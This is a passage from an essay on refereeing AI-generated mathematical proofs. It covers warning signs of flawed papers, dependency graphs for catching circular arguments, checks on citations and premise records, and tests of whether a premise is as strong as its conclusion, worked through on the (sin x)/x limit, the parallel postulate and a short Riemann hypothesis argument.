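| 4. The approach conflicts with a known impossibility result | Good |
| 5. Firm claims turn into "seems to work" by the end | Little; the tone can stay confident throughout |
| 6. Technicalities begin without a new idea | Some; long technical work by AI does sometimes succeed |
| 7. The paper doesn't build on previous work | Almost none as a glance at the references; the citations still need checking |
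| 8. The paper spends pages on standard material | None |
| 9. The paper dwells on practical or philosophical consequences | None |
| 10. The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Good, but needs expertise |

This is a considerable loss, since Aaronson estimated, perhaps not quite seriously, that the first sign alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. The signs that still work concern the mathematics, so they take longer to check.

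Aaronson added in the comments that a suspect paper never discusses the barriers earlier work met or how its own argument overcomes them. This sign now gives false alarms, as Moshkovitz's complaint about the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows. Aaronson warned that a paper can fail some of his ten tests and be right, or pass them all and be wrong.

### A reading order for two hours

Two hours is about a quarter of the time a referee normally spends, so it is too short to certify a paper, but it may be enough to find out whether the paper has dealt with the main difficulty. The following order is based on habits referees described in interviews, though the interviews don't show how many errors it would catch.

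1. State the claim exactly. Write out the main theorem with all its hypotheses and compare it with the abstract. If the theorem begins with an "assume" that the abstract leaves out, the paper proves a conditional result, and the reviewer may already have found the premise that matters.
2. Find the step where the known difficulty should be overcome. An expert will often know where it is. Anyone else can read a survey to learn where earlier attempts stopped, then look for the page on which this paper gets further. Nagoya University's *Links to Tao’s blog articles* (2018) includes advice by the mathematician Terence Tao on finding such "jumps in difficulty".
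3. Ask what is new there. It might be a construction, an estimate or a large computation that earlier authors lacked. If the step uses only standard tools, the difficulty may have moved into a premise. A commenter on Aaronson's post recalls Tao's joking "law of conservation of difficulty", which says that nobody can prove a hard theorem just by translating it into another setting and applying standard methods there.
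4. Try the argument on a special case and on a nearby false statement. The special case should be one where the answer is known and the critical step still has work to do.
5. Only then read line by line, beginning at the critical step and working back through the results it uses.

We can try the fourth step on the three-line argument for Goldbach's conjecture by replacing "prime" throughout with "prime that is one more than a multiple of 4", such as 5, 13 or 17. The new argument is as valid as the old one, but its conclusion is false, because the sum of two such primes is always 2 more than a multiple of 4 and so can never be 8. This does not refute the original argument, but it shows that lines 2 and 3 use nothing special about primes, so line 1 must supply every fact about primes that the proof needs.

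The same commenter on Aaronson's post describes a claimed proof that P differs from NP. It relied on a lemma about 3SAT, the version of k-SAT with three variables in each constraint, that ruling out each of exponentially many possible solutions takes at least a fixed amount of time. The same reasoning would make 2SAT hard too, although 2SAT has a fast algorithm. The author replied that the lemma was false for 2SAT because of that algorithm. By that reasoning, the lemma can hold for 3SAT only if 3SAT has no fast algorithm, which is what the paper was supposed to prove.

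In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes submitting a long paper that claimed to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer thought the paper very unlikely to be correct and, without looking for an error, advised formalising it in Lean. Fukui did so over several months, with AI agents doing most of the typing.

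The argument used induction on the number of distinct primes of a certain kind that divide the entries. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but not the general step. In that step, the manuscript relied on certain polynomials not being squares of other polynomials, when it needed them never to take square values. The first property does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, a square. Fukui had to add the missing claim as a hypothesis, and the result is now conditional on it. A reader who started with the general step and tried small values might have found the problem in an afternoon.

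Fukui calls the reviewer's judgement a forecast, not a finding. Any verdict based on Aaronson's signs is also a forecast, and a reviewer who rejects a paper on that basis should say so.

### Trust and scarce attention

Referees check some authors' proofs less carefully than others'. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), nine mathematicians judged six arguments that the researchers attributed to either colleagues or students. Most accepted the arguments attributed to a colleague but were more critical when the same arguments were attributed to a student. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who found serious errors in his own published work, thought this kind of trust was dangerous. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* quotes his remark that a difficult technical argument that is by a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct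 is "hardly ever checked in detail".

Mathematicians often trust cited results too. In a survey described by Dreher and Heinze (2018), 40 German mathematicians said that, on average, they frequently accept a theorem if its proof appeared long ago and nothing has contradicted it. Full professors relied on the literature less than their junior colleagues did, and their caution may be justified. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) cites evidence that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem, although it comes from the reviews of one careful reader, George Bergman.

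AI authorship removes some of this misplaced trust, but it also removes useful information. Referees told Greiffenhagen that they consider an author's record in the area, and an unreleased model has no public record in any area. One editor said correctness was "100% the responsibility of the author" and also 85% that of the referee. It is unclear who takes on the author's responsibility when nobody at the company has mastered the proof. The referee may also have no author to question. Nick Katz exposed the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by emailing him questions until he asked one that Wiles could not answer.

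Referees' attention was already scarce before AI-generated proofs. Leading journals ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance before anyone checks its correctness, and editors told Greiffenhagen that there were too many papers and too few referees. Tao predicted in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that AI-generated proofs would overwhelm a system that relies on volunteers, even if every proof were correct and well written.

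AI checkers can help with the shortage. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes one that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints after the company's internal review had missed them, though the main conclusions survived. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, points out that a person can verify a specific objection in minutes, while certifying a whole paper could take weeks. A report of no errors saves less work, because it doesn't show that the paper is correct.

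### Proof as a social process

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification of computer programs could never inspire the confidence that mathematical proofs do. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem because people read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and that hardly anyone will do this with a long formal derivation. Their description of mathematics is supported by Greiffenhagen's interviews, where editors said that errors typically surface after publication, when someone tries to use a result.

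After a proof assistant has checked a paper, referees still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper, which Fukui argues is now the real review. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) quotes a speaker who overlooked this job and expected that referees would only have to decide whether the result was interesting. On Fukui's view, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about the form it would take, since the social process now centres on matching the statement to the paper.

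Fukui's main example is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is more than 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it within a day, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers. They could do this because experts had put the hypothesis into Mathlib years earlier and argued over the details. An early version of the formal statement would have been trivially false if Lean had assigned the value zero to the zeta function at 1, where the function is undefined.

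The reply is convincing for a famous problem that others stated in advance. It is weaker for an ordinary paper whose author also chooses the formal statement, and it does not apply to the many October results that OpenAI released without a Lean proof. Even for computer-assisted proofs, the *Annals of Mathematics* requires referees to check the human part "in the traditional manner" (policy quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, 2026). A reviewer with two hours should therefore spend most of them on the statement and its definitions if a paper has a Lean certificate, and on the critical step if it doesn't.

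### The August 2026 audit of OpenAI's proofs

On 1 August 2026, two months before its much larger release, OpenAI announced ten results with AI-generated proofs and Lean formalisations. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) assessed 18 reports on the ten chapters as they stood on 27 August and found no surviving confirmed substantive error in any main result. The audit is most useful as an example of how to state what reviewers did and did not check.

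It sorts problems into four categories. A *confirmed error* requires a statement shown to be false, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample. An *unresolved gap* is a necessary step without enough justification, and an *expository omission* is a missing derivation that a reader can recover. *Verification incomplete* means the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge either way.

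The last category matters because it keeps "I found no error" separate from "I checked this". One reviewer of chapter 1 recalculated a central constant, about 0.6044, but declined to claim to have rederived every analytic estimate. Two reviewers of chapter 8 found no error, but one asked for minor revision and the other for major revision because some analytic passages were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki marked the chapter as incompletely verified rather than averaging the two opinions.

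Reviewers can be wrong too. An early report on chapter 6 objected that a lemma had a condition the wrong way round. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula but did not apply to the original. The reviewers withdrew it and recorded why. Anyone who gives extracted text to an AI reviewer should check each objection against the typeset page.

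The audit is not independent, because Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the reviews. They disclose this and their use of AI in writing the article, and warn that the 18 documents should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one report each.

A circular argument may contain no false statement or invalid inference, so it would not count as a confirmed error. The closest of the four categories is an unresolved gap, but the fit is awkward. A reviewer looking for circular arguments should therefore also list the premises they accepted without checking and note which conclusions depend on each.

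## Listing the premises and tracing what depends on what

Listing the claims that each proof uses makes circularity easier to spot, even when the steps involved are many pages apart. The list can be drawn as a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from each claim to every claim its proof uses. If the argument is circular, some path of arrows leads from a claim back to itself. Finding such a loop is quick once the graph exists, and most of the work is in correctly identifying which claims each proof uses.

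### From prose to a graph

A reviewer can build the graph in three steps.

1. Number the claims. Include the lemmas and theorems, but also any unnumbered equation, construction or passing remark that the argument needs.
2. Next to each claim, write the numbers of the claims its proof uses and the page where it uses them.
3. Mark each claim as proved here, proved in a cited source, assumed, or built into a definition. A step the author calls obvious counts as assumed until someone writes out a proof.

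Every claim without the mark "proved here" is a premise.

Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, sets out rules for this kind of record. An arrow should mean that the proof uses the claim, not just that the paper mentions it or that the two statements are similar. Park also separates joint premises from alternative proofs. If claim 9 needs both claim 4 and claim 7, the graph should include both arrows. If the paper proves claim 9 once from claim 4 and again from claim 7, the reviewer should choose one proof, because a loop through claim 7 does no harm when the proof from claim 4 is sound. These rules are sensible, but Park has not yet tested whether they help reviewers find errors.

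### Finding a loop by sorting

Arthur Kahn published a simple method in 1962 for putting the claims in an order where each comes after everything it uses.

1. Cross off every claim that uses no other claim.
2. Cross off any claim if you have already crossed off everything it uses. Repeat until no more claims qualify.
3. If claims remain, start at one of them and keep following arrows to other remaining claims until you reach one for the second time. The claims between the two visits form a loop.

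The third step always works, because every remaining claim uses itself or another remaining claim, and there are only finitely many to visit. If nothing remains, the graph has no loop. The running time grows in proportion to the number of claims plus the number of arrows, so a computer can sort thousands of claims in less than a second.

Some of the leftover claims may not be circular themselves, since a claim that only uses a circular lemma also stays on the list. An equally fast method by Robert Tarjan finds the groups of claims that depend on one another.

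If the sort succeeds, one more pass in the same order finds the premises behind each result, since every proved claim also depends on the premises of the claims it uses. If the main theorem's premises include an assumption that nobody has proved, the theorem is conditional on it.

### A worked example: the limit of (sin x)/x

At x = 0 the expression (sin x)/x is 0/0, which has no value, but it approaches 1 as x approaches 0 (with x in radians). L'Hôpital's rule gives this limit in one line. The rule is that if two functions both approach 0, then under mild conditions their ratio has the same limit as the ratio of their derivatives. The derivative of sin x is cos x and the derivative of x is 1, so the limit is cos 0, which is 1.

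The proof depends on the derivative of sine, which textbooks usually work out from the definition of a derivative. Expanding sin(x + h) gives

(sin(x + h) − sin x)/h = cos x · (sin h)/h + sin x · (cos h − 1)/h

For the right-hand side to approach cos x as h approaches 0, (sin h)/h must approach 1, which is the limit the one-line proof was meant to establish. The other fraction, (cos h − 1)/h, must approach 0. The usual proof of that needs the same limit, because it rewrites the fraction as −(sin h)/h times (sin h)/(1 + cos h).

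| No. | Claim | Uses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The limit of (sin x)/x at 0 is 1 | 2, 3, 6 | Proved here |
| 2 | L'Hôpital's rule | – | Proved in a cited source |
| 3 | The derivative of sin x is cos x | 1, 4, 5 | Proved in a cited source |
| 4 | The addition formula for sine, and sin²x + cos²x = 1 | – | Proved in a cited source |
| 5 | The limit of (cos x − 1)/x at 0 is 0 | 1, 4, 6 | Proved in a cited source |
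| 6 | sin x approaches 0 and cos x approaches 1 at 0 | – | Proved in a cited source |

Sorting removes claims 2, 4 and 6 and then stops. Claim 1 is waiting for claim 3, claim 3 for claims 1 and 5, and claim 5 for claim 1. Following the arrows from claim 1 gives the shortest loop:

```
1. The limit of (sin x)/x at 0 is 1
      |                   ^
      | uses              | uses
      v                   |
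3. The derivative of sin x is cos x
```

The loop appears only because the table lists what the textbook's proof of claim 3 uses. A reviewer who accepted the derivative of sine as a known fact and left that entry blank would have crossed off every claim.

Even authors who know about this fault can let it pass. *Standard Examples*, a page from a University of British Columbia calculus text, uses L'Hôpital's rule on (sin x)/x as its first example without mentioning the circularity. Two examples later, it applies the rule to (qˣ − 1)/x and adds a footnote explaining that the reasoning is circular. This does little harm in a lesson on how to use the rule, because the students already know the derivatives, but it would matter if the calculation were the only proof of the limit.

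Longer loops are harder to notice. *Area Inside the Circle* (Siadat, 2017) describes one that runs through several chapters of ordinary calculus books. To find the area of a circle, the books integrate √(1 − x²) by a substitution that needs the derivative of sine. That derivative needs the limit of (sin x)/x. The books prove the limit by squeezing a slice of the circle between two triangles, and they calculate the area of the slice with a formula that comes from the area of the circle.

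Siadat avoids this circularity by comparing lengths instead of areas. An arc of angle θ on a circle of radius 1 has length θ, which is more than sin θ but less than sin θ + (1 − cos θ). Both bounds approach 1 when divided by sin θ, so the limit follows without a formula for area. Siadat then finds the area of the circle by filling it with thinner and thinner triangles.

A different definition of sine also removes the loop. The lecture notes *Complex numbers* define it by a power series, because it makes little sense to speak of a complex angle:

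sin x = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …

A general theorem, whose proof has nothing to do with sine, allows us to differentiate a power series one term at a time. The result is 1 − x²/2! + x⁴/4! − …, which is the series that defines cos x. Claim 3 now uses this theorem and the two definitions, and no longer uses claim 1:

```
1. The limit of (sin x)/x at 0 is 1
      |
      | uses
      v
3. The derivative of sin x is cos x
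      |
      | uses
      v
7. The series for sine and cosine (definitions)
8. Differentiating a power series term by term (theorem)
```

Lean users start from a similar definition. Mathlib's *Trigonometric and hyperbolic trigonometric functions* defines sine from the exponential function, which Mathlib's *Exponential Function* defines by its power series.

So whether the one-line proof is circular or sound depends on how the paper defines sine, and a reviewer has to know which definition it uses. An author who defines sine by a series and later uses it as a ratio of sides in a triangle must also prove that the two agree. That proof need not be circular. As t increases, the point (cos t, sin t) moves around the circle of radius 1 at speed 1, so by time t it has covered an arc of length t, which is what an angle of t radians means.

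### Loops that do no harm

A proof by induction can look circular in the graph. For example, the inductive proof that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 uses the formula for n = 9 to prove it for n = 10, so a reviewer who gives the whole formula one number will draw an arrow from it to itself. If each case has its own number, the arrows run from 10 to 9 to 8 and so on down to 1, where a direct calculation proves the formula. Park avoids the false loop by recording induction as a rule of inference with its own temporary assumption.

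The reviewer needs to check that the chain of claims always ends. Suppose someone tries to prove the Collatz conjecture by saying that n reaches 1 because the next number in its sequence does. The next number is smaller when n is even but larger when n is odd, so nothing guarantees that the chain stops. It stops for every n exactly when the conjecture is true. The induction therefore assumes the conjecture, even if the author never listed it as a premise.

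Two lemmas can also support each other by induction. If lemma A for n uses lemma B for n, and lemma B for n uses lemma A for n − 1, each trip around the loop lowers n by one and the argument is sound. If each uses the other for the same n, the argument is circular. Writing the value of n on each arrow is enough to tell the two cases apart.

Proof by contradiction is harmless for a different reason. To prove P, the author assumes that P is false and derives a contradiction without using P. As *DAG-Math* (2025) explains, P depends on that completed sub-argument, and the temporary assumption applies only within it.

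Theorems of the form "the following are equivalent" are often wrongly flagged as circular. An author may show that A implies B, B implies C and C implies A. None of these three claims depends on another, and together they don't establish that A is true. The argument is circular only if the author then treats A, B or C as proved on this basis alone.

When a loop turns up, Park recommends checking whether the graph shows an equivalence as a use, or mixes alternative proofs or different versions of the manuscript. If the loop remains after these checks, the reviewer should report it, because deleting an arrow to make the sort succeed would hide the fault.

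### Loops that are easy to miss

A graph can also look sound when the argument is circular, because one claim appears under two numbers. Suppose a paper on Goldbach's conjecture defines r(m) as the number of ways to write m as a sum of two primes. A lemma stating that r(2n) ≥ 1 for every integer n ≥ 2 is the conjecture in other notation. The reviewer will see a loop if the lemma's proof uses the conjecture under its usual name. But if the paper assumes the lemma without proof, the graph has no loop, and the lemma looks like an ordinary premise. It helps to write every claim out in full, without the paper's abbreviations, and give the same number to claims that then read the same. Park warns against merging too freely, because one formula can mean different things under different assumptions. Claims that take some work to prove equivalent should keep separate numbers, and the reviewer can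 compare their strength later.

An author can also choose a definition that makes the claim hold automatically. In *Proof of lim (x to 0) of sinx/x and circular proofs*, a thread on Physics Forums, one contributor's favourite definition of sine and cosine consists of two addition formulas, the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1, and the statement that (sin x)/x has limit 1. The limit then needs no proof, which is legitimate as long as somebody proves that functions with all four properties exist. That existence proof has to include a proof of the limit. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the definition to the claim that such functions exist.

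Constructions raise the same problem. A paper might say, "For each n from 2 upwards, let p(n) be the smallest prime p such that 2n − p is also prime." But p(n) exists for every n only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Whenever an author writes "let" or "choose", the reviewer should ask what guarantees that the object exists and add that guarantee to the list.

Loops between papers are easy to miss because each paper can list the other's theorem as proved. But two papers that cite each other need not be circular, as Park points out. Suppose theorem 1 of the first paper uses theorem 2 of the second, and theorem 5 of the second uses theorem 1 of the first. This is harmless unless theorem 2 depends on theorem 5. The reviewer has to combine the two papers' dependency graphs theorem by theorem and record the version of each paper. For a batch of AI-written manuscripts that build on one another,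 the agent should supply one graph for the whole batch.

Software can draw a first version of the graph. In *KnowTeX*, Uskuplu, Moss and de Paiva (2026) present a free tool that reads a paper's LaTeX source (the code used to typeset it), proposes arrows, and colours any loops red. They tested it on a project with 218 statements, whose authors had recorded 403 arrows by hand. Without using those annotations, the tool found 76% of the arrows, and 90% of the arrows it proposed were correct. It missed 95, mainly because dependencies were often expressed in words or notation instead of numbered references.

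This is good enough for a reading map but weak for detecting circularity, since one missing arrow hides a loop. If the tool missed arrows independently at that rate, it would find all four arrows of Siadat's loop only about a third of the time. One of its rules also matches defined terms only with statements that come later in the text, so that rule misses an early lemma's reliance on a later definition. But when KnowTeX used the authors' own annotations, it missed only one arrow. It makes sense to ask an AI agent to include such annotations when it writes the paper, and then to check them.

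### Citations as premises

A citation is a premise whose proof, if one exists, is in another source. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system of AI agents that writes and checks research-level proofs. It reports that, without a dedicated check, a "high percentage" of the citations from strong models such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 contained some error. The paper doesn't give a figure, and newer models have since replaced both. Some citations had invented theorem statements, wrong attributions or web addresses that did not exist. Others pointed to a real source that did not contain the claimed result.

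Models with access to a search engine make a different kind of citation error. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. After the model was trained to use search tools, it seldom invented papers but could still misquote real ones. In one answer it attributed a "classical result" about the sizes of prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but doesn't contain the result. This is worse for a reviewer than an invented paper, because a quick search would expose the invention.

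QED's prover must state each cited theorem exactly, say where it appears, and show that its conditions hold. A separate agent then checks five things:

- The web address works.
- The title and authors match.
- The source contains the statement at the place given.
- The quotation matches the source word for word.
- The proof applies the theorem correctly, with all its conditions satisfied.

The prover must also present the argument as a tree of subgoals under the main claim, with no loops or unconnected pieces. Each condition of every cited theorem appears as its own subgoal, which makes it harder to skip.

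An and colleagues tested these rules by removing them one at a time on two probability problems. Without the required format, the prover cited theorems without stating them and sometimes got them wrong, which invalidated the steps that relied on them. Without the separate check, one attempt relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. Two problems are too few to measure how much the rules help, but the rules were designed to prevent these failures.

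The one-line proof of the limit of (sin x)/x would still pass the five checks. The calculus book is real, it states that the derivative of sin x is cos x, the quotation is accurate, and the conditions hold. The tree of subgoals has no loop either, because it stops at the cited theorem. To find the circularity, a reviewer has to open the book and check what its proof uses. Nobody can do this for every citation, so a reviewer should start with those that support the critical step and those whose subject is closest to the conclusion.

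### The premise record

A reviewer should require an AI agent to submit a record of its premises with the paper. At a minimum, the record should list each premise, the exact statement in its source, and every place where the argument uses it. A few more entries make it possible to find loops that pass through a source. For the derivative of sine, a full entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
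|---|---|
| Premise | For every real number x, the derivative of sin x is cos x |
| Status | Proved in a cited source |
| Exact source statement | The theorem word for word, with authors, title, edition and page |
| Where the argument uses it | Claim 1, in applying L'Hôpital's rule |
| Conditions, and where the paper verifies them | x is in radians; stated on page 1 |
| Definitions it depends on | Sine as a ratio of sides in a right-angled triangle |
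| What the source's proof uses | The addition formula and the limit of (sin x)/x, **which is claim 1** |
| Who checked the entry | The agent wrote it; a reviewer confirmed it against the book |

The last field keeps the agent from approving its own work. Park also distinguishes evidence for an arrow from a reviewer's acceptance of it, and adds that agreement between several AI models does not count as acceptance. Automatic scanners can fill in part of the record for proofs in Lean.

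The most serious fault in a record is a missing premise, and checking the existing entries won't reveal it. A better test is to pick a few claims near the critical step, hide the agent's list of what each one uses, and write a new list from the text of the proof. If the new list contains something the agent left out, the reviewer should send the record back before relying on the graph.

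## Testing whether a premise is as strong as the conclusion

Once a reviewer has a list of unproved premises, they can judge how much each one assumes by checking whether it follows from the conclusion, given a *base theory* of facts that a reader may use without proof. The base theory must be too weak to prove both the premise and the conclusion by itself, because any two statements it proves trivially imply each other.

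### Reverse mathematics

In the 1970s, Harvey Friedman started the programme now called reverse mathematics, which makes such comparisons exact. Its usual base theory contains basic arithmetic and a limited form of induction. The theory's only rule for making sets is that a set of whole numbers exists if a computer program could decide which numbers belong to it. To measure a theorem, logicians look for an extra axiom that proves it over the base theory, then try to prove the axiom from the theorem. This second proof, the *reversal*, shows that no weaker axiom would have been enough.

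One theorem from first-year analysis is that an increasing sequence of numbers with an upper bound has a limit. Over the base theory, it is equivalent to the axiom that the entries of any infinite list of whole numbers form a set. The base theory doesn't prove this axiom, because someone checking a list for 17 may wait forever without learning whether it will appear.

The theorem follows quickly from the axiom. We can list the fractions that some term of the sequence exceeds, and by the axiom those fractions form a set. The limit is the least upper bound of that set.

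For the reversal, take a list f(1), f(2), f(3), … with no repeats and form the sums

s(n) = 2^(−f(1)) + 2^(−f(2)) + … + 2^(−f(n))

The partial sums s(n) increase and never exceed 2, so by the theorem they have a limit s. To check whether a number k is on the list, we can take n large enough that s − s(n) < 2^(−k). If k first appeared after step n, it would add 2^(−k) and push the sum above s. So k is on the list only if it has appeared by step n. A program given s can therefore decide which numbers are on the list, and the base theory then proves that the set of those numbers exists. The theorem about limits and the axiom about lists are equally strong. By contrast, the intermediate value theorem, which is taught in the same course, needs no extra axiom.

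Reviewers can seldom work this way. They would have to translate the paper into a language limited to numbers and sets of numbers, and the result might be too coarse to help. Most theorems that logicians have measured fall into one of five levels of strength, and any two claims provable in the base theory count as equivalent, however little they have in common.

A rougher base theory is usually good enough. It consists of the textbook facts a specialist would accept, except the conclusion and anything whose only known proof uses the conclusion. The reviewer should list the facts each comparison relies on, so that someone else can object to a specific one.

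### Five tests

A reviewer can start by trying to derive the premise from the conclusion, which takes about a minute for the three-prime version of Goldbach's conjecture. If the derivation works, the two claims are equivalent given the facts it used, and the argument has not made the problem any easier. This applies only if the derivation needs the conclusion. If it works without the conclusion, the reviewer has proved the premise, which supports the author's argument. A failed attempt shows little, since the premise may be stronger than the conclusion or the reviewer may have missed a derivation.

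The reviewer can then ask what other open problems the premise would settle. The modularity conjecture, from which Ribet derived Fermat's Last Theorem, would also have settled a conjecture of Helmut Hasse's about functions attached to elliptic curves, so it was the stronger claim. Strength alone isn't a fault, but a premise with many unrelated consequences deserves suspicion, especially if specialists disbelieve some of them. If the reviewer can't think of any other consequences, the premise may still be strong, because perhaps nobody has looked for them.

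The third test is to weaken the premise and check whether the conclusion still follows. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles needed modularity only for semistable elliptic curves, and that version turned out to be provable. Sometimes the weakened premise is already a theorem, so the proof is complete. But if each weakening of the premise weakens the conclusion equally, the argument probably just restates the conclusion in other terms. Since there are many ways to weaken a statement, a few failed attempts don't show that the premise is the weakest possible.

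A reviewer can next look for a model, a mathematical world in which everything in the argument other than the suspect premise holds but the conclusion fails. If one exists, nobody can prove the conclusion from the rest of the argument alone, and the suspect premise must be false in that model too. This is the most decisive of the tests when it works, although it can't distinguish a premise equivalent to the conclusion from a stronger one. In number theory, a reviewer rarely has a suitable model and must use a similar object instead, such as the Epstein zeta function that Claude used as a control.

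The final check is to compare the length of the argument from premise to conclusion with the known difficulty of the problem. If specialists have failed for a century and the paper gets from premise to conclusion in half a page of textbook material, the difficulty is almost certainly in the premise. This is only a reason for suspicion. In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial showed that the sensitivity conjecture, a question about the complexity of yes-or-no functions, was equivalent to a statement about the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Hao Huang proved the cube statement in about two pages in 2019. The 1992 result was half the proof of the conjecture, so a reviewer would have been wrong to dismiss it as a mere restatement.

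### The parallel postulate

Euclid assumed that if a line crosses two others and the inside angles on one side add up to less than 180°, then the two lines meet on that side. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove this from his other assumptions, but many succeeded only by assuming something else in its place.

In a 1663 lecture at Oxford, John Wallis assumed that for any triangle, there are triangles of every size with the same angles. Suppose a line crosses two others at A and B, and the inside angles on one side add up to less than 180°. Wallis slid the line at B towards A without changing its angle. Just before it reaches A, it must cross the line through A, forming a small triangle. By his premise, there is a triangle with the same angles whose base is the full length AB. Its other two sides lie along the two original lines, so those lines meet.

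Wallis openly assumed that every triangle has similar triangles of every size, which he thought as natural as Euclid's assumption that one can draw a circle of any size. But this premise fails the first test, because the parallel postulate implies it. Under the postulate, one can copy two angles of a triangle at the ends of a base of any length. They add up to less than 180°, so the sides meet, and the third angle matches because the angles of every triangle add up to 180°. Weakening the premise doesn't help, because the existence of even one pair of similar triangles of different sizes implies the postulate.

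Adrien-Marie Legendre's substitute is harder to recognise. He had already proved, without the parallel postulate, that the angles of a triangle never add up to more than 180°. He then supposed that they fall short by some amount d and argued as follows.

1. Take a triangle ABC with a shortfall of d and place a copy of it, turned round, against the side BC. Its far corner D lies inside the angle at A.
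2. Draw a line through D that meets both sides of the angle at A. This makes a larger triangle that contains both copies.
3. When a triangle is cut into smaller triangles, their shortfalls add up, so the larger triangle falls short by at least 2d.
4. Repeat the construction to get 4d, 8d and so on. Eventually the shortfall exceeds 180°, which is impossible.

So d is zero, the angles of every triangle add up to 180°, and the parallel postulate follows. The calculation is correct, but in step 2 Legendre assumed without proof that any point inside an angle lies on a line that meets both sides.

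Most readers would accept that. Eugenio Beltrami's work of 1868 provided a model in which to test it. The model treats the inside of a circle as the whole plane and the circle's chords as straight lines. With a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles, under which the rim is infinitely far away, all of Euclid's assumptions hold except the parallel postulate. That fails because through a point not on a given chord there are many chords that never meet the given one. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky had developed this *hyperbolic geometry* about forty years earlier, but without a model to show that it was as consistent as Euclid's.

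Legendre's step fails in the circle. Let the two sides of an angle run from A to the points P and Q on the rim, and choose a point D inside the angle, between the chord PQ and the rim. If a chord meets both sides of the angle, the part of it inside the angle lies on A's side of PQ, so it misses D. Wallis's premise also fails. In hyperbolic geometry, a triangle's area is proportional to the amount by which its angle sum falls short of 180 degrees, so triangles with the same angles have the same size.

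With this model, a reviewer can find the assumption that stands in for the postulate in any supposed proof of it by checking each step inside the circle until one is false. Legendre, who died in 1833 after publishing several attempts over some forty years, had no such model, but he could still have run the first test. Given the parallel postulate, a line through D parallel to one side of the angle meets the other side, and a line from anywhere beyond that meeting point through D must cross the first side. This short argument derives Legendre's premise from the postulate.

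### A short proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Suppose an AI research agent submits a two-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof uses the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise, μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number of them. The *Mertens function* M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for n up to x. For example, M(6) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 = −1.

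The agent says that "by standard estimates" M(x) = O(x^(1/2+ε)) for every ε > 0. This means that for each ε there is a constant C such that |M(x)| is at most C times x^(1/2+ε). The claim is plausible, since the values of μ look rather like coin tosses, and in N tosses the surplus of heads or tails is typically around √N. The rest of the paper is the following derivation, which is correct. Odlyzko and te Riele give much the same argument in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*.

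1. When s has real part above 1, ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and 1/ζ(s) is the sum of μ(n)/nˢ.
2. Since μ(n) = M(n) − M(n − 1), regrouping the terms turns the second sum into the sum of M(n) × (1/nˢ − 1/(n + 1)ˢ).
3. The bracket is the integral of s/x^(s+1) from n to n + 1, and M(x) doesn't change between whole numbers. Therefore

   1/ζ(s) = s ∫₁^∞ M(x)/x^(s+1) dx

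4. Let r be the real part of s. By the assumed bound, the size of the integrand is at most C/x^(r+1/2−ε), so the integral converges whenever r > 1/2 + ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the right-hand side defines an analytic function (one with a derivative everywhere) for all r > 1/2.
5. For r > 1, that function times ζ(s) equals 1. Analytic functions that agree on one region agree wherever both continue, so the product is 1 for all r > 1/2, apart from the point s = 1, where ζ is undefined. At a zero of ζ the product would be 0, so there are no zeros with r > 1/2.
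6. A symmetry of the zeta function, its functional equation, pairs each zero with real part between 0 and 1/2 with one between 1/2 and 1. There are none of those either, so all the zeros in question have real part exactly 1/2.

The first test shows that the agent's premise is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1912 that the hypothesis implies the premise. Odlyzko and te Riele state the equivalence as a known fact, as does Hurst (2026) in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*. If ζ has no zeros to the right of the line Re(s) = 1/2, then 1/ζ(s) grows slowly there, and a standard formula recovers M(x) by integrating along a line just to the right of 1/2.

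Weakening the premise also suggests that it is as strong as the conclusion. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, note that if M(x) = O(x^θ) for some exponent θ, then ζ has no zeros with real part above θ. A bound with exponent 0.9 excludes only zeros with real part above 0.9, and the trivial bound |M(x)| ≤ x excludes only those with real part above 1, which Euler's product over the primes already rules out. The agent's six steps turn any bound on M(x) into an equally strong statement about zeros. They also take less than a page, while the problem had been open since 1859.

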